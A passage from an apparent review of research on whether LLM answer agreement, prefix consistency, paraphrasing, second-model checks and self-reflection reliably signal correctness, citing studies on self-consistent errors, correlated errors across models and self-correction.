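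These savings depend heavily on the target accuracy. For GPT-OSS-120B on science, a plain vote took about 45,000 tokens to achieve 75% of the improvement and 2.5 million to achieve 99%, so most of the tokens went on the last four percentage points of accuracy. At the 75% target, quadratic weighting needed about 65% as many tokens as a plain vote, a far smaller saving than the headline figure.

Prefix consistency was a poor choice when a model was already nearly always right. Nemotron3-30B solved 90% of AIME problems with a single chain and 97% with a large vote. Quadratic weighting used 1.44 times as many tokens as a plain vote to achieve 99% of that improvement, while the stopping rule of Aggarwal and colleagues used only 0.21 times as many. Iwase and colleagues suggest combining the two methods in future work, since one changes the weight of each vote and the other determines when to stop.

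They also checked whether the gains came from new answers that appeared only in the rewritten endings. They calculated the accuracy of an ideal selector that always picks the right answer if any chain contains it. At the same token budget, this accuracy was nearly the same with and without rewritten endings, so the gains came from the weighting rather than from better candidate answers.

### How much of the signal is agreement?

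Right answers could have a higher reproduction rate than wrong ones even if stability added no evidence of correctness beyond agreement. If the kept text had no influence on the rest of the chain, each answer would come back as often as it appears in fresh samples. Right answers would then come back more often because they are usually more common than individual wrong ones.

The kept text clearly had some influence. GPT-OSS-120B was right in 33.8% of chains across the 100 science problems, and 73 of those problems had both right and wrong chains, so its average accuracy on those 73 was at most 46%. Without any influence from the kept text, right answers would have come back at most 46% of the time, but they came back 66% of the time.

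It is less clear that keeping more of the reasoning makes the test better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Iwase and colleagues varied how much they kept for GPT-OSS-20B. The table shows the percentages of right and wrong answers that the model gave again, and the gap between them.

| Share kept | AIME, right | AIME, wrong | AIME gap | Science, right | Science, wrong | Science gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
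| 75% | 87.8 | 42.6 | 45.2 | 55.4 | 14.0 | 41.4 |
| 50% | 78.6 | 28.6 | 50.0 | 48.1 | 8.6 | 39.5 |
| 25% | 73.0 | 17.1 | 55.9 | 45.0 | 5.9 | 39.1 |

If the model kept none of the first chain, the second would be a fresh sample, and the test would measure only whether two independent answers match. If the signal came mainly from the kept reasoning, the gap should shrink as the cut moves towards the beginning. The gap grew by about ten points on AIME and shrank by about two on science. The clearest benefit of a late cut is that it uses fewer tokens. Keeping the first 25% of each chain and writing three new endings did worse than a plain vote on all three mathematics benchmarks at a budget of 250,000 tokens, although it did better than the standard settings on science at larger budgets.

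The AUROC comparison also left out the most obvious alternative, the share of sampled answers that match a chain's own answer. Other figures from the experiment allow a rough comparison. GPT-OSS-120B gave both right and wrong answers to 23 AIME problems. On 21 of them, the right answer was the most common one among all the first and second answers. Scoring each chain by how common its answer was would rank every right chain above every wrong one on those 21 problems, so the average AUROC would be at least 0.91, compared with 0.67 for prefix consistency. On the science problems, the same reasoning gives a lower bound of only 0.60, which doesn't show whether either signal is better.

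This comparison favours agreement, because agreement uses 128 chains and their rewritten endings to judge each answer, while prefix consistency uses one of each. A single rewritten ending is surprisingly informative for the computation it requires. When many samples are available, though, stability works better as a supplement to the vote than as a replacement. The estimated shares and reproduction rates imply that cubic weighting would eventually choose the right answer on all 23 of the same AIME problems, including the two that a plain vote over all the answers would get wrong.

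### Why right answers might come back

Iwase and colleagues don't claim to know why right answers come back more often. A possible explanation comes from Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026). In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, they cut chains of thought at many points, had the model complete each opening 128 times, and counted the right answers. This measured each opening's "potential", meaning its chance of leading to the right answer.

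The potential often jumped when the model completed a difficult step. One example is a contest problem that becomes easy with the identity n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)². Depending on the model, between 36% and 62% of the correct chains on AIME 2024 contained such a jump. If the jump comes before the cut, most rewritten endings should reach the correct answer again.

Other right chains would fail the test. In 20% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's right chains, the potential stayed near zero until very late, usually because the model had guessed the answer. For Qwen3-32B, the figure was 0%. A rewritten ending would seldom repeat a lucky guess. Unhelpful detours also sharply lowered the potential before the model recovered, in 5% of one model's right chains and 41% of another's. If the chain were cut during a detour, the new ending could easily miss the right answer. An unstable answer may therefore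 be correct, and its instability may or may not be a sign of poor reasoning.

Right answers can also be very persistent in small models. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026), researchers continued the chains of a model with 1.5 billion parameters four times from each of 379 points where it had already reached the right answer. At 348 of these points, all four continuations kept the answer. At 90 points, the researchers inserted a false statement that the model had made an error and that a different answer was correct. The continuations still ended with the right answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the insertion.

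An answer's persistence is evidence of correctness only if wrong answers persist less than right ones. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026) found this difference for answers that settle within a single reasoning chain, although right and wrong answers overlapped in persistence on harder mathematics problems.

### Errors that also come back

The reproduction rates and AUROC figures cover only problems for which a model gave at least one right and one wrong first answer, so they don't measure errors that a model makes in every chain. Ministral3-14B never gave the right answer to 53 of the 100 science problems, so its figures exclude those problems.

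If a model would give the same wrong answer in every chain, it would also give that answer after any rewritten ending. Prefix consistency would then give the wrong answer the highest possible score, as a vote would, and no weighting could recover the right answer because it never appears.

Errors can also be a problem when they are only partly stable. For Nemotron2-9B on science, wrong answers recurred 37.5% of the time and right answers 45.0%. The AUROC was only 0.537, and cubic weighting did slightly worse than a plain vote. Iwase and colleagues acknowledge that the method loses its advantage when wrong answers persist after rewriting.

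The method also requires access to a chain of reasoning that the user can cut and continue. Many commercial providers hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary, so users can't apply the method to those models directly. The experiments tested only models trained for reasoning, and only on mathematics and science problems.

### Repeating an answer in the prompt

An older test of stability doesn't require access to the reasoning. *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Yadkori et al., 2024) proposed putting a candidate answer in the prompt, asking the question again and checking whether the model's probabilities change. A model that has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia should still answer "Canberra" after the prompt has suggested "Sydney". If repeating "Sydney" makes that answer much more likely, the model probably hadn't learned the capital.

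The test tries to distinguish ignorance from variation that has a harmless cause. Some questions have several good answers, so a well-informed model may answer them differently each time. Semantic entropy is high in such cases, even though every answer may be acceptable. Yadkori and colleagues measured instead how much each answer depends on the previous one, using a quantity called mutual information:

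I = Σ p(a, b) ln [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

Here, p(a, b) is the probability that the first answer is a and the second is b, and p(a) and p(b) are the separate probabilities of the two answers. The sum is over every possible pair of answers.

Suppose a model gives each of two possible answers half the time, so its semantic entropy is 0.69 nats. The mutual information between its first and second responses is 0 if the second doesn't depend on the first, 0.19 if the model repeats its first response 80% of the time, and 0.69 if it always repeats it. Semantic entropy is the same in all three cases, but only the last two suggest that the model is relying on the prompt for its answer.

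Under this test, a model that repeats whatever answer it has just seen looks uncertain, whereas prefix consistency would give extra weight to an answer that came back. The difference makes sense because prefix consistency keeps part of the model's reasoning, which can give it good grounds for reaching the same answer again, while the older test keeps only a bare answer, which gives it none. The older test therefore treats stability as a sign of knowledge only if the model's probabilities stay the same whichever answer the prompt contains. A model that always gives the same wrong answer would still pass, with a mutual information of 0.

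A later test on code favoured agreement. Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, adapted semantic entropy and the mutual-information method to programming problems. They sampled five programs per problem and grouped those that behaved the same way. For the mutual-information score, they also added each program to the prompt and asked the model again. They compared each uncertainty score with the share of test cases the model's top program passed.

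A useful uncertainty score should have a strong negative correlation with the share of tests passed. For GPT-3.5 on easy problems, the correlation was −0.56 for the entropy score and −0.22 for mutual information. For CodeGen-6B, an older and weaker model, the correlations were −0.24 and −0.17. Sharma and David suggest that mutual information added little because the programming problems were unambiguous, so there was little harmless variation to separate from variation caused by the model's ignorance.

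In one worked example, they report a mutual information of 2.18 for three groups of programs, but the largest possible value is ln 3, or about 1.10. The weak result may partly reflect how they calculated the score. It also comes from two old models and gives little evidence of how the test would work on questions with several good answers, which Yadkori and colleagues designed it for.

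## The view that neither helps when a model repeats the same mistake

Both signals fail when a model always makes the same mistake. If it gives the same wrong answer in every fresh sample and after every rewritten ending, its agreement and prefix consistency are as high as if it were always right.

Supporters of both signals accept that neither helps when a model repeats the same mistake. They and sceptics disagree about how common such mistakes are, and whether a user who doesn't know the right answer can find them. Sceptics argue that repeated mistakes make up a large share of capable models' errors, so high agreement offers the least protection where people are most inclined to trust it.

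### Self-consistent errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, defined these mistakes precisely. They had a model answer each question once with greedy decoding, then sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. A wrong greedy answer was a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning, and an inconsistent error if any differed in meaning from the greedy answer. They compared meanings using the same method as semantic entropy.

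The questions came from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions. For each model and dataset, the researchers built two test sets, each with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The wrong answers were all self-consistent errors in one set and all inconsistent errors in the other. The table shows how well, by AUROC, four methods separated right answers from wrong ones for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ.

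| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Across four models and both datasets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

Much of this fall follows from the definition, which selects errors that don't vary. Suppose every error and four out of five right answers in a test set have an entropy of 0. The method then ties those right answers with the errors and ranks the other right answers as less reliable than any error, which gives an AUROC of 0.40. The results for the other methods are more informative, because the definition doesn't refer to token probabilities or internal activity. These methods also did worse on self-consistent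 errors for every model and dataset.

The trend with model size is the stronger part of the sceptics' case. Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. They made fewer mistakes overall, but resampling would expose a smaller share of them.

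The count of self-consistent errors depends on the sampling settings. A model that gives a wrong answer with probability 0.95 will give it in all 15 samples 46% of the time, and a temperature of 0.5 makes less likely answers even rarer. With more samples or a higher temperature, the model would probably give other answers to some of these questions. The researchers did not investigate the cause of the errors, but they suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training.

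### How often high agreement is wrong

Kaihua Ding measured this directly in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course ran three models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. They sampled each assigned question 50 times at a temperature of 1, for a total of 265,000 samples on 394 questions. The questions were AIME problems and graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, which have four options each.

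The rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect ordering. It was weakest for gpt-4.1 on GPQA, although gpt-4.1 was the largest of the three models and had the highest agreement. The next table shows the GPQA results.

| Model | Results with agreement of at least 0.8 | Share of those that were wrong |
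|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 50% | 50% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 62% | 36% |
| gpt-4.1 | 77% | 48% |

Answers from gpt-4.1 agreed with each other more often but were not more accurate. Its majority answer was right 48% of the time, compared with 52% for gpt-4.1-mini on the same questions. On 28% of the GPQA questions, gpt-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tested it, even though the participants wrote their own prompts.

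The prompts behind these figures did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. In a separate comparison, asking gpt-4.1-mini to reason first lowered its error rate when agreement was high from 39% to 28%. The case for voting depends on different chains of reasoning reaching the same answer, so the 48% figure may overstate the problem for models that reason before they answer.

Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. Ding sampled answers to 48 GPQA questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders. The accuracy of gpt-4.1-mini's majority answer fell from 50% to 29% when the options were reordered, close to the 25% expected from guessing. For gpt-4.1, it fell from 46% to 39%. The majority answer was the same option in all three orders on only 35% of questions for gpt-4.1-mini and 56% for gpt-4.1. Both models chose D too rarely, whatever that option contained.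 With only 48 questions, the size of these effects is uncertain, but they suggest that a model's samples can agree strongly on a letter even when its answer isn't stable.

The main dataset has other weaknesses. The participants did not record which version of each model they used, and they may have shared code. A few GPQA questions seem ambiguous or seem to have the wrong answer marked as correct, which would make some correct answers look like confident errors. Ding reran part of the comparison with recorded versions from April 2025. The two larger models were equally accurate on 48 questions, and gpt-4.1 again had higher agreement (0.89 against 0.82).

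A small test of newer models used ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. High-agreement answers were wrong 20% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7. An agreement threshold that works for one model may be unsafe for another, even one from the same company.

Low agreement can still be a useful sign that an answer is wrong, even when high agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examines a model that Apple runs on its devices and finds that agreement among five samples was the only low-compute signal that reliably separated right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.19 higher than the next best signal's on trivia questions and 0.11 higher on school mathematics.

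### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Voting works best when wrong answers vary. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Asaad Althoubi tested whether reasoning makes them vary less, using the collision rate, the probability that two independently sampled wrong answers to a question are the same.

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gives five wrong answers: 40, 40, 40, 35 and 50. These five answers form ten pairs, and three of the pairs match, so the collision rate is 0.3. In general, if n answers are wrong and n_a of them have the value a, the rate is

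Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

where the sum is over all the different wrong answers. The rate is 0 if every wrong answer is different and 1 if they are all the same.

Reasoning models usually also differ from other models in size and training, so the effect of reasoning is hard to isolate. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3, which can answer with or without a chain of reasoning using the same weights. Althoubi tested two sizes of the model on five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem. MATH-500, AIME and AMC consist of mathematics problems with open answers. GPQA has four options per question, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, has ten.

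| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The collision rate rose in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, the smaller model produced 522 distinct answers without reasoning and 339 with it. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, it used every available option in both modes but concentrated its errors on fewer of them when it reasoned. A fixed preference for certain letters can't easily explain that change, because the weights stayed the same.

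The rise could be due to a change in which problems the model gets wrong. Once reasoning has solved the easier ones, the remaining problems may be those with an especially tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on problems where the model gave at least two wrong answers in each mode. The rate still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.12, compared with 0.13 in the original analysis. Most of these increases were too uncertain to be convincing individually, so the main evidence is that all nine were in the same direction. The results also come from only one family of models.

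Althoubi found that voting worked nearly as well overall with reasoning as without it, because reasoning also prevents many errors. The distribution of wrong answers matters only when fewer than half of the samples are right, since otherwise the vote almost always succeeds. On average, fewer than half were right on 37% of problems without reasoning and 14% with it. For some of these problems, none of the eight samples was right, so voting could not have solved them with or without reasoning.

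Althoubi also compared four reasoning models with four that didn't reason. On MATH-500, voting removed about a quarter of single-sample errors for both groups. When the right answer appeared in a minority of samples, voting recovered it 9.8% of the time for the reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. A higher collision rate among the reasoning models would produce that difference, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

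Agreement was still informative with reasoning switched on, but less so. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for the 8B model and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the 32B model. In these tests, the models made far fewer errors with reasoning on, but the remaining errors were somewhat harder to detect by resampling.

### Why weighting the votes changes little

If wrong answers cluster, giving less weight to the samples that contain them might improve the vote. Althoubi tried seven ways of doing this, and none of the 280 tests showed a significant improvement over a plain vote. Six of the methods used one signal each: the model's internal activity, token entropy, token probability, response length, agreement, or hedging words such as "maybe". The seventh combined all six signals.

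The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote in 98.5% of cases. In the other 1.5%, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. The weights therefore had little practical effect, though with so few changed answers, an individual test could easily have missed a small improvement.

Utkarsh Bahuguna found a possible reason in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*. Qwen2.5-7B answered each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 64 times. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the letter the model chose was typically hundreds of millions of times more likely than the next most likely letter. This ratio was slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones across the whole benchmark, but it did not detectably differ between right and wrong answers to the same question.

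Bahuguna infers that the chain of reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model writes the letter. The letter's probability then reflects how firmly the chain led to that answer, which may have little to do with whether the reasoning was sound. Althoubi's result for the 8B Qwen3 model fits this account. In the fitted combination of six signals, a high answer probability counted in favour of an answer when reasoning was off and against it when reasoning was on. This reversal did not occur in the 32B model.

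Althoubi's seven methods did not include prefix consistency. Althoubi calculated every signal from responses the model had already produced, while prefix consistency requires the model to write new endings. The failed tests therefore don't contradict the results of Iwase and colleagues, who also found that token probabilities often failed to separate right from wrong answers to the same problem. If the useful differences lie in the chains, making the model redo part of a chain could provide information that the final letter doesn't. But the gains Iwase and colleagues reported were mostly small and came from much larger samples than Althoubi's eight.

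### When voting lowers accuracy

When a wrong answer is more common than the right one, a vote over many samples is less accurate than a single sample. Bahuguna measured how often this happens by comparing the expected accuracy of one sample with that of a vote over 64 samples on each GPQA question. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on other questions were larger than the losses. The biggest loss on any question was 47 percentage points, while the biggest gains were 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama.

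This objection to voting is weaker than the headline percentages suggest. Voting lowers accuracy only on questions where the right answer has a share below one half, and a single sample would usually have been wrong on those too. A user who wants as many right answers as possible would still do better to vote. The danger is that voting can make a wrong answer look reliable, because a question the model occasionally got right now gets the same wrong answer in every vote.

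Agreement among samples did not identify the questions on which voting would do harm. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time. Llama's was right 28.6% of the time, slightly less often than when fewer than half of its samples agreed. Llama's overall accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so its results are weak evidence about more capable models.

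Bahuguna also tested a rule that accepted the leading answer if at least 75% of eight samples agreed and otherwise took a vote over 64 samples. For Qwen, the rule used 37% fewer samples than always voting over 64 and had almost the same accuracy, at 36.8%. It saved computation, as stopping rules usually do, but didn't avoid the harmful votes. Choosing the best number of samples for each question would have put Qwen's accuracy an estimated 10 to 12 points above that of a single sample.

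Bahuguna could not explain why agreement failed. Althoubi proposes that reasoning concentrates the errors, but neither of Bahuguna's models was specially trained for reasoning, so this can't be the whole explanation. The benchmark probably contributes, because its designers wrote wrong options to seem plausible, and a weak model's errors can easily cluster on them.

### Rephrasing the question

A model may repeat a mistake because of the way a question is worded. If so, rewording the question might expose the mistake when more samples of the original prompt would not.

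In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use this idea to classify errors. They repeat each question with different wording, instructions and sampling settings, without adding hints. If the model gives the right answer under any of these conditions, they call the original error a semantic illusion. If it never does and never expresses uncertainty, they call the error a confabulation. They tested 30 paraphrases of each question and found that about ten gave nearly the same classifications.

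Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" in almost the opposite sense, for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. Both definitions still cover a model that gives a different wrong answer to every paraphrase. When a paper reports that a method detects confabulations, readers need to check whether the term refers to errors that vary or errors that persist.

The classification also requires knowing the right answer. An ordinary user doesn't know it and can see only whether the model's answers differ. Even when at least one paraphrase of a question led to the right answer, the median share of paraphrases answered correctly was only 17% for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model. A vote over paraphrases would therefore often still choose a wrong answer, although the disagreement could serve as a warning.

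Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested how useful that warning is for stronger models. They gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from four financial datasets and altered each question in up to ten ways, with three variants of each. The alterations included paraphrasing, translation, reordering the options and adding irrelevant text. They scored how consistent the answers were from 0 to 1 and treated 0.8 or more as high.

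| Consistency | Share of all results | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| High | 89.7% | 5.8% |
| Low | 10.3% | 33.7% |
| All results | 100% | 8.7% |

An answer with low consistency was nearly six times as likely to be wrong as one with high consistency, so rephrasing the question did help identify errors. But 60% of all errors had high consistency, because most answers did, right or wrong. Keeping only the consistent answers would have cut the error rate by about a third. In 78% of the errors that remained, the model gave the same wrong answer to all three variants of the question, so a stricter threshold would have removed few of them.

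These percentages count each question once for every type of alteration, so a mistake that the model repeats can be counted several times. They also cover only finance. Despite these limits, Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence here that the sceptics' concern applies to models much stronger than those Tan and colleagues studied, and that consistency still has some value.

A logical check can catch more errors than paraphrasing a question. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked models to judge pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and this error can be detected without an answer key. But a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is consistent, so this check, like paraphrasing, can't detect its mistake.

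### Asking a different model

A second model may not share the first one's mistakes. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error and found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them.

They used this difference to build a detector called a cross-model probe. It gives the question and the first model's answer to a second model, and a small classifier estimates from the second model's internal activity whether the answer is wrong. The detector then combines this estimate with a similar one from the first model. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, adding the second model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87, still below the 0.94 on inconsistent errors. The probe improved detection of self-consistent errors for all four models on both datasets.

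The verifier's size seems to have mattered more than its independence. In tests on answers from Qwen2.5-7B, replacing a verifier of 3 billion parameters with one of about 70 billion raised the AUROC by about 0.03, while replacing a Qwen verifier with a Llama verifier of similar size raised it by about 0.01. With the largest Qwen verifier, the best combination used none of the original model's internal activity. Size may help because a larger model can answer more of the questions correctly. The method also needs labelled examples for training and a verifier whose internal activity the user can read.

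Other researchers found that models share errors more often than chance would predict. Ding compared gpt-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gpt-4.1 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, about twice as many as expected by chance. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar, with ten matches out of 15. Claude Opus 4.7 had six matches out of 12, which could have been a coincidence.

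*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also supports this, with a much larger comparison of 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models from the same company matched slightly more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Models would be expected to match more often than random choices because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but their agreement is still unreliable when the same tempting option misleads both.

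Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Both models were consistently wrong on the same 159 of 4,264 items. If their errors had been independent, this number would have been about 45. Some of this excess would arise between any two models, because some questions are harder than others.

The low overlap that Tan and colleagues found is compatible with these results. Suppose one model makes 100 self-consistent errors, and a second model answers 70 of those questions correctly, gives the same wrong answer to 15 and gives a different wrong answer to the other 15. The second model repeats only 15% of the first model's errors, but when both models are wrong, they agree half the time. Tan and colleagues measured the first rate, while Ding and Kim, Garg and colleagues measured the second. The 9.6% overlap is probably above chance too, because two models answering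 in free text would rarely give the same wrong answer by accident.

A formula used by Gorbett and colleagues shows what determines the value of a second opinion. Suppose two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 but using a second model that accepts only 10% of false claims reduces it to 6.3%. In this example, a more accurate second model helps more than a somewhat more independent one.

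Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in tests of 15 open models from five families. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

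Adding models has diminishing returns for the same reason. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied ten models judging other models' outputs. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, and the researchers estimate that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. This matches the standard formula for correlated measurements, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21). The correlation was even higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

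Hossain et al. and Zhang et al. both recommend testing the models on a small set of questions with known answers before relying on their agreement. Such a test can estimate how often a unanimous answer is wrong for a particular group of models and type of question, though it can't identify which new unanimous answers are wrong.

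## Does further reasoning test an answer or only confirm it?

A second model costs extra and may share the first one's mistakes, so users often ask a model to check its own answer instead. Many models also recheck their answers unprompted, by continuing to reason at length after reaching a result. If the answer stays the same, that can seem like evidence that it is correct.

An answer's surviving reflection is stronger evidence that it is right when fewer wrong answers survive too. Suppose 70% of a model's first answers are right, and it keeps 99% of those when it reflects. If it also keeps 95% of its wrong answers, 71% of the surviving answers are right, so reflection has added almost nothing. If it keeps only 40% of its wrong answers, 85% of the surviving answers are right.

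### Asking a model to review its answer

In early tests, models' answers were less accurate after the models reviewed them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, studied intrinsic self-correction, in which a model tries to correct its answer without feedback from people, tools or other models. They had a model answer a question, review its answer and then answer again with the review in its context. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after each round.

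| Model | Questions | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | School mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Commonsense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | School mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | Commonsense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | School mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

GPT-3.5 kept about three quarters of its first answers on the mathematics problems. When it changed an answer, it went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right.

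Earlier studies had reported large gains, but they used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right. With the answer key, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3% on mathematics and from 75.8% to 89.7% on commonsense questions. The score couldn't fall, because the model never had a chance to change a right answer.

The wording of the request may also matter. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 91.5% to 88.0% after one round of review with a prompt to report any serious problems, but only to 91.0% with a prompt to verify the answer and explain. The test had only 200 questions, so the difference could be chance, but Huang and colleagues argue that a request for review can itself bias a model towards a different answer.

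These models are long out of date, and training can improve the result. *REIN* (2026) describes a model trained to reflect on a draft answer and to abstain when it is unreliable. Reflection corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and made 22 of 2,454 right ones wrong (0.9%). This is a clear net gain. But if all the other drafts had stayed the same, the unchanged drafts would have been right 79% of the time, compared with 77% for all drafts. The model also withheld 262 answers, mostly after wrong or unreliable drafts, which may have removed more errors than correction did.

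Other work finds conditions under which self-correction succeeds. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, reports gains with and without external information, though they are more consistent with it. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* finds that self-correction can work with reliable external feedback or large-scale fine-tuning.

The benefit of reflection also depends on how many of a model's sampled answers are already right. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) examines this on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. On questions of medium difficulty, reflection helped when most of the sampled answers were wrong and often did harm when at least half were right. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a model that is right more often has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to lose. On hard questions,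 though, reflection mostly helped even when three quarters of the samples were right.

### Reading an answer from an unfinished chain

A reasoning model may change its answer several times before it finishes, so researchers need a way to see what it would answer partway through. In *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, Liu and Wang (2025) split each chain of reasoning into sentences. After each sentence, they insert the marker that ends the reasoning and have the model answer immediately by greedy decoding.

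The answer convergence ratio is the share of the reasoning chain the model needs before its answer stops changing. If a chain has ten sentences and the answer stays the same from the seventh onwards, the ratio is 0.7. Liu and Wang measured it for a version of Qwen-32B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The most common ratios were near 0 on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, around 0.8 on GSM8K and MATH-500, and near 0.9 on GPQA and AIME 2024.

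An answer that converges early can still be wrong. The model's answers to the factual questions usually settled almost at once, but only 35% were right.

The ratio also can't be computed until the chain ends, because the answer could still change before then. Liu and Wang therefore tested a rule that stops the model once it has given the same intermediate answer a fixed number of times in a row.

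| Questions | Accuracy of full chain (%) | Accuracy with early stopping (%) | Tokens saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 35.0 | 38.4 | 37 |
| GSM8K | 89.4 | 87.6 | 18 |
| MATH-500 | 91.0 | 55.0 | 75 |
| GPQA | 33.3 | 14.1 | 77 |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3 | 13.3 | 82 |

The rule worked well on factual questions and badly on hard mathematics, where the model often repeated a wrong answer for several sentences before it found the right one. A classifier did much better. It was trained on the model's internal activity to predict when the answer had settled, and it kept accuracy on MATH-500 at 90% while using 17% fewer tokens.

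### What reflection changes after the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied complete reasoning chains. Another language model marked every line in which a chain reached a possible answer, and the researchers treated everything after the first such line as reflection. Human checkers accepted 94% of a sample of 426 marked answers. The study covered eight reasoning models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, and 3,427 chains per model from five sets of mathematics problems.

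More than 90% of reflections ended with the same answer as before, and generally fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Reflection used between 17% and 48% of a model's tokens and raised its accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

If most first answers are right, most reflections should confirm them, so these figures alone don't show that reflection is a weak test. How often a model corrects a wrong answer is more informative. In two smaller models that Kang and colleagues trained on long chains, the next answer after a wrong one was right only 4% to 6% of the time.

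They also tested whether training on more reflection would help. They collected chains in which a reasoning model had reached the right answer more than six times, then made copies of each chain that stopped after the first possible answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each set of copies, using the same number of training tokens for each set. Models trained on chains with six answers scored 4.05 points higher than models trained on chains with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and better correction for 0.3.

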